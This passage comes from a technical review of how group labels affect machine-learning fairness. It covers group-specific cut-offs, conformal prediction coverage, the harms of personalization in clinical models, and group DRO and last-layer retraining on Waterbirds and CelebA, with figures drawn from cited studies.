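In the hospital example, the aware model can keep its cut-off of 50% for group A and use 30% for group B. It then flags all 260 people in group B who test positive. Sensitivity there rises back to 80%, and specificity falls back to 80%. The model finds 80 more sick people but raises 180 more false alarms, so overall accuracy drops from 85% to 80%. It doesn't need to make any random choices, because the test works equally well in both groups and their curves coincide.

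These are the same decisions the blind model made, so under label shift a separate cut-off undoes the group label's effect on who gets flagged. The risk estimates are still better, and a doctor who sees 31% instead of 63% might order a second test before starting treatment.

Closing error gaps can cost much more when a score predicts better in some groups than in others. Hardt and colleagues studied the 2003 credit scores of 301,536 Americans and a hypothetical lender who profits from any group of borrowers in which at least 82% avoid default. The most profitable policy sets each racial group's cut-off at the credit score where 82% of its members avoid default. This is equivalent to a shared cut-off on group-aware risk. A single credit-score cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. Under both policies, Black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to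 qualify than other non-defaulters. Giving non-defaulters in every group the same chance of a loan earned 92.8% of the maximum. Equalizing the chance for defaulters as well earned 80.2% and made it slightly harder for non-defaulters in every group to get a loan, which is a form of levelling down. The profits are only illustrative because the data recorded defaults on any of a person's accounts, not on the loan in question.

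Hardt and colleagues also show that error rates are not enough to determine whether a gap needs correcting. They construct two imaginary populations. In the first, applicants' past behaviour relates to the outcome in the same way in both groups, but the most accurate score adds or subtracts an amount based on group membership. In the second, income alone determines the chance of repayment, the groups differ in income, and the most accurate score does not use group membership. Equalising error rates removes a group adjustment in the first population and introduces one in the second. The numbers can be chosen so that scores, groups and outcomes match exactly in both populations, so an auditor who has only those three columns of data cannot tell which population they came from.

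Even where the law permits separate cut-offs, they can give people with equal risks different decisions. In *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) regard this as a form of bias. They measure it by the share of people whose decision differs from the one that a single cut-off on their true risk would give. If we take the aware model's estimates as the true risks and 50% as the right cut-off, the share in the hospital example is 13% (the 260 positives in group B out of 2,000 people). The blind model has the same share. In simulations and two real datasets, Biswas and colleagues found that putting more weight on equality between groups increased this unequal treatment. They acknowledge that the measure requires knowing people's true risks, which is unrealistic where past decisions have shaped the data.

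The objection is strongest if the original cut-off was right. A hospital that finds it unacceptable to miss every sick member of group B considers a missed case worse than a false alarm, and that presumably applies to group A as well. It should first consider a lower cut-off for everyone. In the example, a shared cut-off of 25% restores group B's sensitivity without treating people with equal risk differently. Real scores take many values, so a lower shared cut-off would usually flag more people in group A too and might leave part of the gap. Separate cut-offs are easier to defend as a way to address the remaining gap.

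### Prediction sets and the worst-served group

Some models return a set of possible answers, called a prediction set, instead of a single answer. Developers usually build these sets with conformal prediction. They set aside some cases with known answers and score each one by how badly the true answer fits the model's output. They then choose the threshold that 90% of these scores do not exceed. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold. Coverage, the share of cases whose set contains the true answer, is then about 90% on average, but this level is not guaranteed for any particular group.

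Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, measured how far coverage can fall in one group. In one of their two tasks, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. The background was spuriously correlated with the type of bird, since waterbirds nearly always appeared over water. Each group was a combination of bird type and background, which is a context label. In one setting, an ordinary model with a shared threshold covered 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Those birds made up 2.5% of the cases used to set the threshold, so their shortfall of 39 points lowered the overall figure by only about one point.

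A separate threshold for each group raised their coverage from 51% to 85% without retraining. This works without knowing which bird is in the picture, because the model tests each possible answer against the threshold for that answer's group. For a photograph with a land background, it tests "waterbird" against the threshold for waterbirds on land and "landbird" against the threshold for landbirds on land.

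Octadion and colleagues compared ordinary training with four methods designed to help the worst-served group, using four image models on the bird task and a task of recognising blond hair. The choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 35.8 percentage points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with per-group thresholds. This is partly by design, because per-group thresholds aim for 90% coverage in each group whatever the model. Training alone could also solve much of the problem. In the setting where the ordinary model covered 51% of the worst group, retraining its last layer on data balanced by group raised coverage to 85% with a shared threshold, about the same as with per-group thresholds.

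Equal coverage can create another gap between groups, in the size of their prediction sets. If a model is unsure about one group, it must list more answers to include the right one more often. In the waterbird setting, the worst group's sets grew from an average of 1.08 answers to 1.28, out of a maximum of two. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested how this affects people who use the sets. They asked 600 participants to name a person's occupation from a photograph, name it from a short biography, or identify the emotion in a voice recording. Some participants had no help, and others saw prediction sets that used either a shared threshold or a separate threshold for each group. The groups were age bands for the photographs, and women and men for the other two tasks.

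| Task | Gap in coverage, shared → per-group | Gap in average set size, shared → per-group | Inequality of benefit, shared → per-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11.4 → 2.6 points | 0.75 → 3.16 answers | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| Biographies | 2.7 → 0.0 points | 0.03 → 0.43 answers | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Voices | 3.9 → 0.6 points | 0.07 → 0.71 answers | 1.01 → 1.28 |

The last column compares how much the sets improved participants' odds of a correct answer in the most-helped and least-helped groups, with 1 meaning equal help. Per-group thresholds made the help less equal in all three tasks. With these thresholds, the estimated odds of a correct answer for photographs of older people were lower than with no help, though the difference was not statistically significant.

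Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising the size of the sets instead of their coverage, but their own results only partly support this. On the biographies, another method produced sets that differed in size by only 0.01 answers between women and men, yet its inequality of benefit was 1.34, as high as with per-group thresholds. Octadion and colleagues make a narrower recommendation, to use per-group thresholds where someone must guarantee coverage, as in an audit. They note that where a person acts on the set, its size affects the decision.

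Separate thresholds can also widen gaps when groups are small, because each threshold then depends on too few cases to be reliable. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) describes a test with 12 groups defined by race and education. With a shared threshold, coverage ranged from 86.7% among the 151 Black college graduates to 92.3% in the best-covered group. Using a separate threshold for each group raised coverage for the Black graduates to 92.5%, but it also raised coverage in groups that were already above the target, and the overall gap widened.

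### When the group must be guessed

Using a separate cut-off for each group requires each person's group label at prediction time, and a hospital or company may not have it. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) covers both cases for yes-or-no decisions. When the label is available, the most accurate rule that satisfies a fairness requirement is essentially a cut-off for each group. Otherwise, the developer must train a second model to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group, then use that estimate in the decision. Developers who don't collect people's race may therefore have to infer it to equalise error rates.

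Octadion and colleagues tried this with their prediction sets. They trained a simple model to guess the background of each bird photograph, or the recorded sex of each person in the hair task, and used its guesses to set the thresholds. Training this model required the true group labels, and setting the thresholds required the true answers. Worst-group coverage was within 0.02 of its value with true group labels in 30 of 34 combinations of task, image model and training method. That number fell to 25 with a different way of scoring how well an answer fits.

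Wrong guesses do not affect all groups equally. If the model places a member of a badly served minority in the majority group, that person gets a stricter threshold, and the prediction set is more likely to leave out the right answer. The opposite mistake only makes the set larger than necessary. High overall accuracy in guessing the group does not rule out failure. One of the four failures occurred with a guessing model whose AUROC was 0.999, and none occurred at 0.945, the lowest AUROC in the study.

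Guessing people's group also assigns them a sensitive label they never gave, and the label is sometimes wrong. Octadion and colleagues would allow guessing only where the operator already holds the attribute lawfully, or in an audit that never affects decisions about individuals. For those decisions, they recommend asking people for the label and getting their consent.

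## Can a group get worse predictions by supplying its label?

In the hospital example, the group-aware model widened the gap in sensitivity, but it was at least as accurate as the blind model in both groups. A label can also make predictions less accurate for the people who supply it. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2023) looks for this harm by comparing how different models perform on the same group, rather than comparing one group with another.

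They set two conditions. Write R(g; r) for the error rate in group g when its members report the label r, and R(g; none) for their error rate under a blind model trained on the same data. Rationality requires that a group do at least as well with its label as without it:

R(g; g) ≤ R(g; none).

Envy-freeness requires that no group do better by reporting another group's label:

R(g; g) ≤ R(g; g′) for every other group g′.

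If both conditions hold, people who want the most accurate prediction and know only their group's averages have no reason to lie about their label or withhold it. An individual can still get a worse prediction by supplying the label, because the conditions concern averages.

Whether the conditions hold also depends on the measure. In the hospital example, both hold for the error rate but fail for sensitivity in group B. The aware model misses every sick member of group B, most of whom would be flagged if they withheld the label or claimed to belong to group A.

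With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the label cannot raise any group's error rate, because the best model that uses the label minimises the error in each group separately. Real models have limited data and flexibility, so this guarantee does not apply to them. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained two models on the records of 1,152 patients to detect sleep apnea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Both were logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs and convert the total into a risk, but only one received the patients' sex and age band.

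| | Patients | Training error without labels | Training error with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| All | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

The labels lowered the overall error but raised it for men under 30 and women over 60. An audit of error gaps could have missed this because the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error shrank from 27.1 points to 20.9. The increases reflect only about one more mistake among the young men and three more among the older women. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the harm also appeared in test data.

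### How the harm arises

Suriyakumar and colleagues also use an invented population of 101 people to show how this can happen. The model's only inputs are sex and age, and it flags anyone who scores above zero. The scores below are one set that produces their result.

| | People | True state | Mistakes without labels | Score with labels | Mistakes with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | Healthy | 0 | +3 | 24 |
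| Young men | 25 | Sick | 25 | +1 | 0 |
| Old women | 25 | Sick | 25 | +1 | 0 |
| Old men | 27 | Healthy | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Without labels, the model cannot tell anyone apart. It flags nobody, because 51 people are healthy and 50 are sick. The model with labels starts at −1, adds 2 for being young and adds 2 for being female. Since each attribute always adds the same amount,

score(young women) + score(old men) = score(young men) + score(old women).

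To catch the sick young men and old women, the model must give both groups positive scores. The right-hand side is then positive, so the left-hand side must be too, and the model must flag at least one of the two healthy groups. It flags the 24 young women because flagging the 27 old men would cause more mistakes. Total mistakes drop from 50 to 24, but all 24 are now on young women, for whom the blind model was always right. A young woman would get more accurate predictions by withholding her labels or claiming to be an old man, so the model violates both conditions.

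The apnea results show the same diagonal pattern, with young women and older men gaining most while young men and older women lost. One would expect this if the effect of sex on apnea risk changed with age, but other causes could also produce it.

Giving each combination of sex and age its own term solves the invented case. It does not help if a group needs a different weight on another input, for example because a blood test is more informative for its members. Suriyakumar and colleagues construct such a case, where a model that adds only a constant for each group improves predictions for two groups and worsens them for the third.

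Choosing between models can also cause harm. Developers often train several candidates and keep the one with the lowest overall error. Suppose a hospital can afford only one of two blood tests, and the second is hard to interpret without knowing the patient's group. Group A has 100 patients and group B has 300.

| | Blind model, test 1 | Blind model, test 2 | Aware model, test 1 | Aware model, test 2 |
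|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in group A | 10 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Mistakes in group B | 60 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 115 | 70 | 45 |

The hospital chooses test 1 without the label and test 2 with it, so mistakes in group A rise from 10 to 15. This happens because the hospital picks one test for everyone based on total mistakes, not because the label makes either test worse for group A. Using test 1 for group A and test 2 for group B would reduce the total to 40.

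Small samples are another cause. In one of Suriyakumar and colleagues' examples, the training data contain 60 sick and 65 healthy members of a group. The aware model flags none of them, which seems to save 5 mistakes compared with a blind model that flags everyone. But in the full population, 130 of the group's 250 members are sick, so using the label adds 10 mistakes. The same failure can occur if the group's base rate changes after training. The training method can also cause worse predictions, because most methods minimise a smooth stand-in for the error rate, and a single extreme case can then shift the predictions for a whole group.

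### Simple indicators, combinations and separate models

Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for such harm in six clinical datasets, which ranged from a few hundred patients to more than 20,000. The models predicted sleep apnea, heart disease or death in intensive care. The labels were age and sex in five datasets, and age and HIV status in the other. The standard approach in medicine is a logistic regression with simple indicators, meaning one term for each attribute, as in the four-group example. With this approach, they report a statistically significant violation in error rate for at least one group on four of the six datasets. (Their table of results shows five.)

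Some of these findings may be due to chance. The six datasets contain 28 groups, and the researchers tested each at a 10% significance level. If the labels had made no difference to anyone, tests of rationality alone would still flag at least one group in about two of the datasets, on average. The study is better evidence that such harm occurs than of how common it is.

The study compared simple indicators with two more flexible methods. Intersectional indicators give each combination of groups, such as women over 60, its own term. Separate models learn every weight from one group's data alone. In the apnea data, which has 26 inputs, a model with either kind of indicator needs only about 30 coefficients. Six separate models need about 160 in total, and the model for women under 30 must learn its coefficients from fewer than 50 patients.

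The table shows how the error of logistic regressions on test data changed, in percentage points, compared with a blind model. Negative numbers are improvements.

| | Simple indicators, overall | Separate models, overall | Separate models, most-helped group | Separate models, least-helped group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | +1.0 | −7.0 | −21.7 | +7.8 |
| Heart failure with shock, many hospitals | +0.4 | +0.9 | −13.0 | +8.6 |
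| Heart failure with shock, one hospital | −0.3 | −2.2 | −7.9 | 0.0 |
| Heart disease | +1.3 | −2.6 | −10.6 | +8.4 |
| Intensive care, age and sex | +0.2 | −3.2 | −20.8 | +0.6 |
| Intensive care, age and HIV status | 0.0 | −0.4 | −3.5 | +23.3 |

Simple indicators barely changed the overall error. Separate models lowered it on five of the six datasets, sometimes by a lot, but on four of them at least one group's error rose by more than 7 points. Separate models work well where groups differ in many ways and each has enough data.

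Intersectional indicators can shift the harm from one group to another. In the shock data from many hospitals, simple indicators harmed older men. Intersectional indicators fixed that but harmed older women. The effect also depends on the type of model. On the same data, separate logistic regressions raised one group's error by 8.6 points, while separate random forests, which combine many decision trees, lowered the error in every group. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that checking for harm is the most reliable way to avoid it.

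### Can a test detect the harm?

Checking requires enough people in every group. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, define the benefit of personalization as the smallest reduction in error that any group gets from supplying its label:

γ = the minimum over all groups g of R(g; none) − R(g; g).

Every group gains if γ is positive, and at least one loses if it is negative. They give an example from census records, with eight groups defined by sex, race and immigration status. On the half of the data held out for testing, the labels lowered the overall error from 19.5% to 19.3%, but six of the eight groups did worse. The overall error still fell because the largest group, about 15,000 White men, gained 0.4 points. The estimated γ was −2.8 points, the loss among 667 non-White men recorded as residents.

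Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. With k attributes there are d = 2ᵏ groups, and a test set of n people has only m = n/d in each if the groups are equal in size. Suppose an auditor must decide whether every group gains at least ε or at least one group gains nothing. Let P be the average of the probabilities of the two possible mistakes, so that tossing a coin gives P = 50%. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, prove a lower bound on P. For yes-or-no predictions, there are populations in which even the best test has

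P ≥ ½ × [1 − √((1 + ε²)ᵐ − 1) / (2√d)].

For example, with 10,000 test patients, three attributes and a required gain of one percentage point, there are 8 groups of 1,250 people and P is at least 46.8%, barely better than a coin toss. Lowering the bound to 25% would require about 22,000 people per group, or 176,000 in total. Even then, the bound does not guarantee that a test with an error that low exists.

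Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved an earlier bound and concluded from it that nobody could reliably test a model with 19 or more yes-or-no attributes, even with data on all 8 billion people in the world. Nineteen attributes make 524,288 groups of about 15,000 people each. Their formula then gives a minimum error of 97%, which cannot be right because a coin toss is wrong only 50% of the time. The conclusion still holds, because the newer formula gives 49.9%, which is barely better than a coin toss.

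These are worst cases, because the term 1 + ε² corresponds to a population in which exactly one of the two models is right about each person. In practice, a blind and an aware model usually agree about most people, as they did in Coots and colleagues' diabetes study, and this reduces the noise and makes a small gain easier to see. If the models disagree about only 10% of people, the general version of the theorem replaces ε² with ε²/0.1, and the 176,000 people in the example become about 17,600, which is still more than many clinical datasets contain.

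Cornelis and colleagues applied their bound to a model that predicts whether an intensive-care stay will exceed three days. They added two labels, age (under or over 45) and race (White or non-White), and tested the result on 13,337 patients. Overall error fell by 0.3 points. Among the 696 younger non-White patients, it seemed to rise by 2.2 points, or about 15 extra mistakes. But any test of whether the labels reduce error by at least 0.2 points in every group would itself have an error of more than 40%. They suggest a developer in this position would probably keep the model without the labels.

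Judging whether this one group lost accuracy requires knowing how often the two models disagreed about its members. If they disagreed on 50 patients, chance would typically produce a difference of about 7 mistakes, so a loss of 15 would be fairly convincing. If they disagreed on 300, the typical difference would be about 17, and a loss of 15 could easily be chance. An auditor should therefore count the disagreements in each group as well as the errors.

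Whether labels help also depends on the outcome being predicted. When Cornelis and colleagues predicted the length of stay itself, the same labels improved predictions in all four groups, most of all for the younger non-White patients. The bound for that task was below 5%, so it did not prevent testing. Squared error in days can reveal small improvements that a yes-or-no prediction hides.

### Giving each group its best model

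If a group does better without its label, developers can give that group the blind model's predictions and keep using the aware model for everyone else. In the four-group example, this removes all 24 mistakes. In the apnea data, using the blind model for men under 30 and women over 60 would lower the overall training error from 19.4% to 19.1%. Unlike levelling down, this approach doesn't make predictions worse for anyone.

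Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this on 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury who were receiving continuous dialysis, about half of whom died. A logistic regression with simple indicators for sex and race had an overall test error of 27.1%, 1.4 points lower than without the labels. The error fell by 8.1 points for white men but rose by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" race category. The text of the paper gives a different range of changes but identifies the same two groups as harmed. Men in the "other" category would have lowered their error by 5.6 points by reporting any different race, so the model also failed the test of envy-freeness.

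Going back to the blind model would undo the harm to these two groups. It would not help Black women, because the labels had slightly lowered their error. Even so, their error with the aware model was 55.5%, worse than a coin toss. A separate model lowered it by 33.1 points according to the results table, or 37.3 according to the text. A group can satisfy the rationality condition and still get very poor predictions, because the condition only compares one model with another.

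The guarantee that nobody loses applies only to the data used to choose the models. If developers try many models on a small group, the best one may have scored well by chance, so they need fresh data to confirm the choice. They also need to know each person's group. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes a method that works without this information. One model learns to sort people into groups, and each group has its own predictive model. The paper measures success partly by the share of people for whom the assigned model does at least as well as both the pooled model and every other group's model.

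### Letting people choose whether to disclose

Another option is to let people decide whether to supply the label. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) introduces systems that tell people how much more accurate their prediction is likely to be if they supply it. The simplest version lets people choose between the aware model and the blind one. Other versions let people report only some attributes, and may use a different model for each set of answers. The developer removes questions that do not reliably improve predictions. People who decline to answer should get predictions at least as accurate, on average, as the blind model's.

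In the four-group example, only young men and old women have a reason to supply their labels, and if they do, everyone gets the right prediction. In intensive-care data with HIV status and age, one version of the system estimated that HIV-positive patients over 30 would gain 21.5 points of accuracy by also giving their age. Younger HIV-positive patients would gain nothing, so the system does not request their age.

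Joren and colleagues tested these systems with logistic regressions on six clinical datasets. On the apnea data, the ordinary aware model had a test error of 29.1%. Letting people opt out lowered it only to 28.9%, but using several models lowered it to 24.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting models to groups, which a hospital could do without offering a choice. The systems with several models had the lowest overall error on all six datasets and improved predictions for every group on five. On the sixth, one group's test error was 1.6 points higher than with the blind model, even though the method chooses models to prevent this and its choice had appeared safe in the training data.

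A developer might instead let people withhold their label and then guess it from the records of similar patients. This removes the protection opting out should give. On the intensive-care data with HIV status and age, one version of this approach had an overall error 7.7 points higher than the blind model's.

No patients took part in these experiments. Joren and colleagues assumed that people would report an attribute whenever the estimated gain was positive, and they left studies with real users to future work. Real people may misunderstand the estimates or care more about privacy than a small gain in accuracy. Refusing to answer can also reveal information about a person's group. In the four-group example, anyone who declines is probably a young woman or an old man.

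Voluntary disclosure also makes later testing harder. If the groups that gain least stop reporting their labels, developers can no longer measure how well the model works for them, and retraining on the remaining data could introduce new errors. Joren and colleagues suggest separately asking people to volunteer their labels for monitoring or improving the model.

All of these remedies assume that people want accurate predictions. That assumption is reasonable for a screening test, but Joren and colleagues note that it fails for a score that determines who gets a transplant. A patient waiting for a liver benefits from a higher score whether or not it is accurate, so they have a reason to report whichever label raises it.

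## How much does training with group labels help the worst-served group?

Developers can also use labels in training and leave them out at prediction. Researchers have tested this mostly on image collections in which a model can find the right answer for the wrong reason. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the best-known one, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. As in Octadion and colleagues' bird task, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images are very unevenly spread:

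| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of these images, so a model can do well in training by recognising the background. This match is a spurious correlation, a link that holds in the training data but not everywhere the model may be used.

In this research, a group is a class (the right answer) paired with an attribute, such as waterbirds on land. The attribute can be a context label, as in this example, or a group label. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model predicts whether a person has blond hair, and the attribute is the person's recorded sex. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Nobody could supply the group at prediction time, because it includes the right answer.

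*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports results for ordinary training, which minimises average error. On Waterbirds, the model correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land and 96.3% of waterbirds on water, but only 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. On CelebA, it recognised 89.1% of blond women and 47.2% of blond men, a 42-point gap in sensitivity. Average accuracy was above 95% on both datasets.

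### Ways to train with the labels

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains the model on whichever group it currently serves worst. Write θ for the model's parameters, n_g for the number of training examples in group g, and ℓ for the loss, a number that is larger when a prediction is worse. The objective is

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the examples in group g. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples instead, so 56 images out of 4,795 hardly affect it.

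In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, with all weights equal at the start. It repeatedly measures each group's average loss L_g and updates the weights, in the form given by Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η L_g) / Σₕ qₕ · exp(η Lₕ).

Between weight updates, the algorithm adjusts θ to lower the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g. The step size η controls how fast the weights change. If η is 0.1 and one group's loss is higher than another's by 1, its weight grows by about 10% relative to the other's at each update. If that difference persists, the ratio between the two weights grows by a factor of about 2.7 over ten updates.

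Sagawa and colleagues found that this fails if the network can memorise its training data. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss is close to zero in every group, so weighting the groups differently has little effect. They limited how closely the network could fit the data, either by strongly penalising large parameters or by stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images.

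| | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The same limits that help group DRO make ordinary training worse for the smallest groups. A network that cannot fit every training example will make some errors, and minimising the average loss concentrates them in groups with few examples. Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing, so Sagawa and colleagues added a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is chosen by trial. With the strong penalty, the added term raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

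Balanced resampling is simpler than group DRO. The developer discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest, or draws from small groups more often. Discarding leaves only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, yet *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% with it. Resampling fixes each group's weight in advance, whereas group DRO adjusts the weights during training according to which groups are hard. This difference matters when the smallest group is not the hardest. On MultiNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards another, Sagawa and colleagues found that drawing equally from every group lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, while group DRO raised it to 77.7%.

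A third method changes only the network's last layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer adds these up with weights to produce an answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether an ordinary network had learned to recognise the birds. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained without any mismatched images, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had learned the features of the birds, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

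Kirichenko and colleagues train the network normally, freeze every layer except the last, and refit that layer on a small set in which all groups are equally common. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the refitting step as a logistic regression on the network's features. Kirichenko and colleagues got much better results when the images used for refitting had been held out of the original training. The method can only reweight features that reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important features in earlier layers. They improved worst-group accuracy on several datasets by using features from all layers.

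Developers can also give a network a separate last layer, called an output head, for each sex or background, on top of shared earlier layers. Each head can weigh the features differently, and it needs less data than a separate model would because the groups share the features. If the group label is missing at prediction time, the developer has to average the heads' outputs or guess which head to use.

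### Published results up to 2023

The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. AFR (automatic feature reweighting) also refits the last layer, but it gives more weight to high-loss examples instead of balancing the groups.

| | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None for training | 72.6% (97.3%) | 47.2% (95.6%) |
| Group DRO | All training images | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
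| Last-layer retraining | A smaller held-out set | 92.9% (94.2%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| AFR | Only to choose the final model | 90.4% (94.2%) | 82.0% (91.3%) |

Liu and colleagues report the figures for ordinary training and group DRO. A comparison in *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures for last-layer retraining, and one in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for AFR.

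On CelebA, group DRO classifies at least 88.9% of each group correctly, so sensitivity for blond women and blond men can differ by at most about 11 points, down from 42. Last-layer retraining does about as well with far fewer labels, but part of its success may come from the labelled images themselves. The held-out Waterbirds set has 1,199 images, balanced between land and water backgrounds, so it lacks the spurious correlation the method is meant to remove.

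Differences of two or three points between methods mean little here, because different teams using the same type of network have reported worst-group accuracies from 60.0% to 85.5% for ordinary training on Waterbirds.

### Labels for fitting and labels for choosing

Developers normally train many versions of a model, with different penalties and training times, and compare them on a validation set of cases held out of training. They can use group labels both to train each version and to choose the final one by its worst-group accuracy instead of its average accuracy.

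Idrissi and colleagues measured both effects. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. The table gives the worst-group accuracy on test data, averaged over the four datasets.

| | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
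| Ordinary training | 57.9% | 73.5% |
| Balanced subsampling | 68.4% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 65.6% | 80.5% |

With ordinary training, using group labels to choose the model improves results for the worst-served group by 15.6 points. Using labels to train the model as well adds another 5.3 points with subsampling and 7.0 with group DRO. If developers don't use labels to choose the model, training with them adds 10.5 points with subsampling and 7.7 with group DRO. A developer who can label only a small part of the data should therefore start with the validation set.

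The advantage that earlier papers credited to special training methods is also much smaller in this comparison. With a wide search over training settings and group labels used to choose the final model, ordinary training reached worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% in the earlier table.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the choice of model has such a large effect because selecting for average accuracy usually favours weaker penalties and longer training. Under these conditions, a network memorises rare cases instead of learning from them. A small number of labels can be enough to avoid this. Their method kept a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 validation images, but it fell to 76.0% with half as many.

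Real validation sets may be less helpful than these. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several methods with little data and with the spurious correlation also present in the validation set, as it would be in a hospital that has only its own records. The validation sets had so few cases from the small groups that choosing a model became unreliable. If a group has five validation cases, one lucky guess raises its accuracy by 20 percentage points, which can decide which model is chosen.

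### Guessing the groups

If the training data has no group labels, a developer can try to find the badly served cases from a model's mistakes. Just Train Twice, a method from Liu and colleagues, trains an ordinary model briefly and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model on data in which each of those examples appears many times.

On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These birds made up 19.1% of its mistakes, compared with 1.2% of the training images. Replacing each mistake with a random image from the same group lowered the final worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 86%, so the method works mainly by finding the right groups, not particularly difficult images. Averaged over four datasets, it closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO.

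Just Train Twice, which trains without group labels, still needed them to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues found that the method's lead over ordinary training almost vanished when they searched equally widely for the best settings for each. Across four datasets, Just Train Twice averaged 74.1% worst-group accuracy and ordinary training averaged 73.5%.

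Developers may instead have group labels for only some cases. Spread Spurious Attribute, one of the methods Rudner and colleagues compared, uses a labelled validation set to learn to predict the attribute, then labels the training data with its predictions. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA, close to that of group DRO with every label. For CelebA, it needed labels for the roughly 20,000 validation images, about an eighth of the number of images in the training set.

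Guessed group labels can be wrong, however. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) warns that badly inferred groups can prevent the second stage of training from working, and that guessed labels raise ethical concerns about misuse. Delzer and Bender tried a tool that groups images by the regions that influenced a model's decision. Developers most need such a tool when the features are complex or the smallest groups are tiny, but it worked poorly in those cases.

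Developers may also have labels for one relevant attribute but not others. Gourabathina and colleagues revealed one identity at a time in CivilComments, such as whether a comment mentions Black people, and measured the worst result across all identities. Ordinary training reached 48.0%. Group DRO reached 66.7% when the known identity was Black, 62.9% when it was LGBTQ and 63.3% when it was Muslim. Refitting the last layer on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, with the known identity used only to choose the model, gave 62.8%, 63.1% and 61.5%. Training on the known label therefore added at most 4 points over this refitting, which is within the spread between repeated runs. Gourabathina and colleagues also prove that leaving a group out of group DRO can sometimes make predictions for that group worse than ordinary training would.

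### Results in 2025 and 2026

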